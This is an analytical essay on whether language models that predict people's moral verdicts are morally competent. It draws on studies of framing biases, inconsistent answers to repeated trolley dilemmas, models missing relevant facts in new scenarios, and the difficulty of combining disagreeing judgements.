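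In medicine, researchers can check whether patients recovered after following the advice that raters liked. Moral advice has no equivalent outcome to check. An observer can find out whether an apology ended a quarrel, but that doesn't show whether the person owed the apology. High ratings still show that people find the advice acceptable, which is useful to a company designing a chatbot. Errors in highly rated advice are also more serious, because people act on advice they trust. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that the chatbot's advice affected users' moral judgements even though it was inconsistent.

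### From predicting verdicts to judging well

Someone who treats accurate prediction as a sign of good judgement relies on an argument with four premises:

1. On the cases tested, the model gives the verdict that most people give.
2. Most people are right about those cases.
3. The model reaches its verdicts by responding to what makes them right.
4. It will respond in the same way to new situations, including those in which nobody has picked out the relevant facts beforehand.

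For average ratings of short, familiar scenarios, the first premise is often close to true. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, use an example from arithmetic to explain why this isn't enough to show moral competence. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce this mistake, so we wouldn't call it good at mathematics.

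The effect of such mistakes depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose every question has two possible verdicts, most people are right on a share q of the questions, and the model matches the majority on a share a. If the model's mismatches have no connection with the majority's mistakes, the share of questions that the model gets right is

q − (1 − a)(2q − 1)

If the majority is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8) and the model agrees with it 90% of the time (a = 0.9), the model is right 74% of the time. Perfect prediction would raise this only to 80%. On a subject where the majority is right only 40% of the time, a model with 90% agreement would be right 42% of the time and a perfect predictor 40%, so better prediction would make the model's verdicts slightly worse. Nobody can measure q by collecting more opinions, because it takes a moral argument to show that a majority is mistaken.

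### The same verdict for the wrong reasons

The third premise faces what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Matching verdicts can't rule this out. For example, models that shared people's opinion of a whistleblower attributed different motives to him than people did. Researchers can, however, change details that should make no moral difference and see whether the model's verdict changes.

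Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that the wording of a question can determine a model's answer. The first study in their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the benefits of an act against a moral rule.

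Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting. In a preregistered second study with 490 people, the models showed the omission bias again, and all except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not.

An invented example shows how researchers can separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a user asks a model "Should I tell my sister about her husband's affair?" 100 times, and it answers "no" 80 times. The user then asks "Should I keep the affair from my sister?" another 100 times, and it answers "no" 40 times. The model therefore recommends silence 80 times under the first wording and 60 times under the second. The average of 70% reflects the bias towards inaction, and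 the bias towards "no" moves each result ten points away from that average.

The omission bias isn't clearly a moral error. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who agrees might welcome a model that hesitates to recommend harmful acts. The models' greater altruism doesn't count against them either, since a good adviser may be less selfish than the average person. The preference for "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory implies that whether a woman should learn of an affair depends on how her brother words his question.

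In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) report a similar effect. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' choices, and they conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold. That conclusion is too broad, since researchers can average over labels and question orders, but it does apply to studies that used a single format.

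Identical questions can produce conflicting advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway trolley, and 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
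| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o advised some users to pull the lever in the trolley problem and others not to, though nothing in the question explained the difference. This variation would be useful for predicting how public opinion divides, but it is a fault in an adviser because each user sees only one answer and may take it for a settled judgement.

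Researchers can score a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios. Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, reports that models' scores were largely unrelated to their results in mathematics and coding. A company therefore can't assume that a model that has improved at mathematics has also improved at moral reasoning. But a model can also imitate good reasoning, so a high score would reduce the facsimile problem without removing it.

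### Finding the facts that matter

A moral scenario in a psychology paper is usually a few sentences long, and nearly every detail matters. Real situations also contain many details that don't. Kilov and colleagues give the example of a passer-by who notices an injured person and ignores the day of the week and the light. They argue that a model given a standard scenario doesn't have to pick out the relevant details itself, and they ran two experiments to find out how much difference this makes.

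In the first, the researchers gave 12 scenarios from published collections to six models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information it would need. Lay people recruited online did the same, and the researchers kept the best human response to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

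In the second experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language from unpublished stories. A moral philosopher chose 12 of the edited stories, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time professional philosophers also wrote responses, and 586 people compared the responses.

The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score β such that

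P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Lay people have a score of 0, so a system with a score of 0.33 would beat them in about 58% of comparisons. The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features, with the implied win rate against lay people in brackets. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| System | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
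| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Philosophers | not tested | – |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered, and two of these, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighing it. The models did better once they had a list of features to work with. None differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than lay people at identifying what further information it needed.

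Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking, but the differences are modest. Even Claude would still win about four comparisons in ten, and GPT-4o and o1 lost their advantage without falling significantly behind. The new scenarios were also unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data, and they lacked loaded words such as "betrayed" that might point to the answer. The experiments can't show how much each change contributed to the decline. Giving models the same new scenarios with and without the irrelevant details would isolate the effect of those details.

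The scores also depend on lay people's opinions, like those in the comparisons with Appiah. On average, 73% of the raters who compared the same two responses to a new scenario chose the more popular one. That is better than chance, but if eight people chose by tossing coins, the more popular response would still get about 64% of the votes on average. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. Their training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or raters without that training may be unable to recognise when it does.

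Few other studies have tested this ability. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence.

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asks for a moral verdict | 68 |
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asks for a justification | 33 |
| Checks consistency between similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
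| Rates the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tests whether the model weighs the relevant features | 23 |
| Tests whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |

The three surveyors found only one paper among the 69 that gave models a raw stream of information, in text-based games, and left them to pick out what mattered. They found none that checked whether the justification a model gave had actually led to its verdict. All three also worked on the buried-features experiment, so they had an interest in finding this gap, and they searched only until July 2025. The counts are still useful because other researchers can check them against the papers.

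### People who disagree

The second premise, that most people are right, assumes that there is one right answer. Snoswell and colleagues doubt this for most complex moral questions. They argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree, and no way of combining their opinions produces a correct answer to score a model against.

Combining opinions can even produce a contradiction. In the invented example below, three people consider whether a woman wronged her friend. All three agree that she wronged her friend only if she made a promise and it still bound her.

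| | She made a promise | It still bound her | She did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. A model that predicted all three majorities perfectly would answer that she made a binding promise and did nothing wrong in breaking it. Snoswell and colleagues cite a proof by Christian List and Philip Pettit that problems of this kind affect every method of combining judgements that meets a few plausible conditions.

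Relying on experts instead of the majority doesn't remove the difficulty, because experts can disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and chose the right response. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all of her choices. It needed a definite answer for every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could approximate the advice of the person who trained it.

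Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable, as people in a diverse society judge one another. A reasonable adviser gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. One advantage of this approach is that researchers can test consistency without knowing the right answer. Testing whether a verdict falls within the acceptable range is harder, because someone has to decide where the range ends. If researchers settle that by asking people, the standard may again include the majority's errors. It is also unclear how much work exists on this, because the survey counts ten papers on whether verdicts are reasonable but later says that nobody has examined the question of an acceptable range.

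### The case for counting verdicts

Defenders can argue that people also judge one another's moral competence by their verdicts. People can't look inside a colleague's mind, so they ask her about hard cases and trust her if her answers are good. Defenders can therefore say that demanding more from a model would be a double standard. Aharoni and colleagues connect this idea to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its conversation.

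But people don't judge each other's moral competence by verdicts alone. Aharoni and colleagues note that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and few people would choose a psychopath as a moral adviser on that basis. People also know a lot about which human abilities go together. A colleague who understands why it is right to release a wrongly convicted prisoner will almost certainly notice when the story is about a rightly convicted one, whereas GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating to both. The demand for fairness therefore supports testing models on a wider range of cases than people would need, because a model's success on one case is weaker evidence of success on the next than a person's would be.

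A second defence is that mathematics is a poor comparison. A mathematician can prove a popular answer wrong without consulting anyone's opinion, but in ethics people's considered judgements are part of the evidence. For example, almost everyone, on reflection, rejects torture for amusement, and that counts against any theory that permits it. Rawls's method, which Delphi's makers invoked, starts from judgements of this kind. If such judgements are evidence, a model that predicts them well has learned something relevant to ethics, not only to opinion research.

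In the 18th century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members, which gives this defence some support. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Opinions within a society are also far from independent, so a real majority is probably right much less than 98% of the time.

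Survey answers also differ from considered judgements, which philosophers usually define as judgements made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. A participant who rates dozens of one-line scenarios for a small payment may not be judging them that way. Predictions of what people would think after discussion and reflection would be better evidence of moral competence, but researchers would first need to collect such judgements to test the predictions.

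Falk quotes a bolder claim from Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, who says the moral reasoning of language models is "way better" than the average person's because a human can learn from only so many books and experiences. Training on a wide range of text is a good reason to expect a model to know which arguments people have made, but a weaker reason to expect it to recognise which one applies to a particular case. Several models in the buried-features experiment had trouble doing that.

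### What a model that only predicts can be trusted to say

An accurate report of what people think is useful to someone making a decision, whether or not the model that produces it is morally competent. A manager who is about to monitor employees' messages needs to know how many of them would consider it a betrayal. A person who has moved to another country may want to know whether a joke would offend. Someone too angry in a quarrel to judge their own behaviour could learn something from hearing that four out of five outsiders think they should apologise.

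For these uses, the model's output should be a claim about people, and each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Most American adults would call this wrong | Accurate predictions on similar questions, checked against a recent American sample |
| About 30% would call it acceptable | Accurate predicted shares, since a correct average can hide disagreement |
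| Religious people would object more than others | Accurate predictions for each group separately |
| People would object because it breaks a promise | Comparison with the reasons people actually give |
| It is wrong | A moral argument |

Even close agreement between a model's answers and people's can't establish that breaking a particular promise would be wrong. A user who concludes that it would be wrong because most people think so is also assuming that most people are right. That assumption may be sensible for a question of manners, where what offends people largely determines what is rude. It is riskier when the majority stands to gain from its opinion or knows little about the people affected.

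A model can also help by listing considerations, such as a promise the user has forgotten or a person the decision would harm. The user doesn't have to trust the model's judgement, because they can decide for themselves whether each point matters. But a consideration missing from the list may still be important, particularly if the user left it out of their description or buried it among other details.
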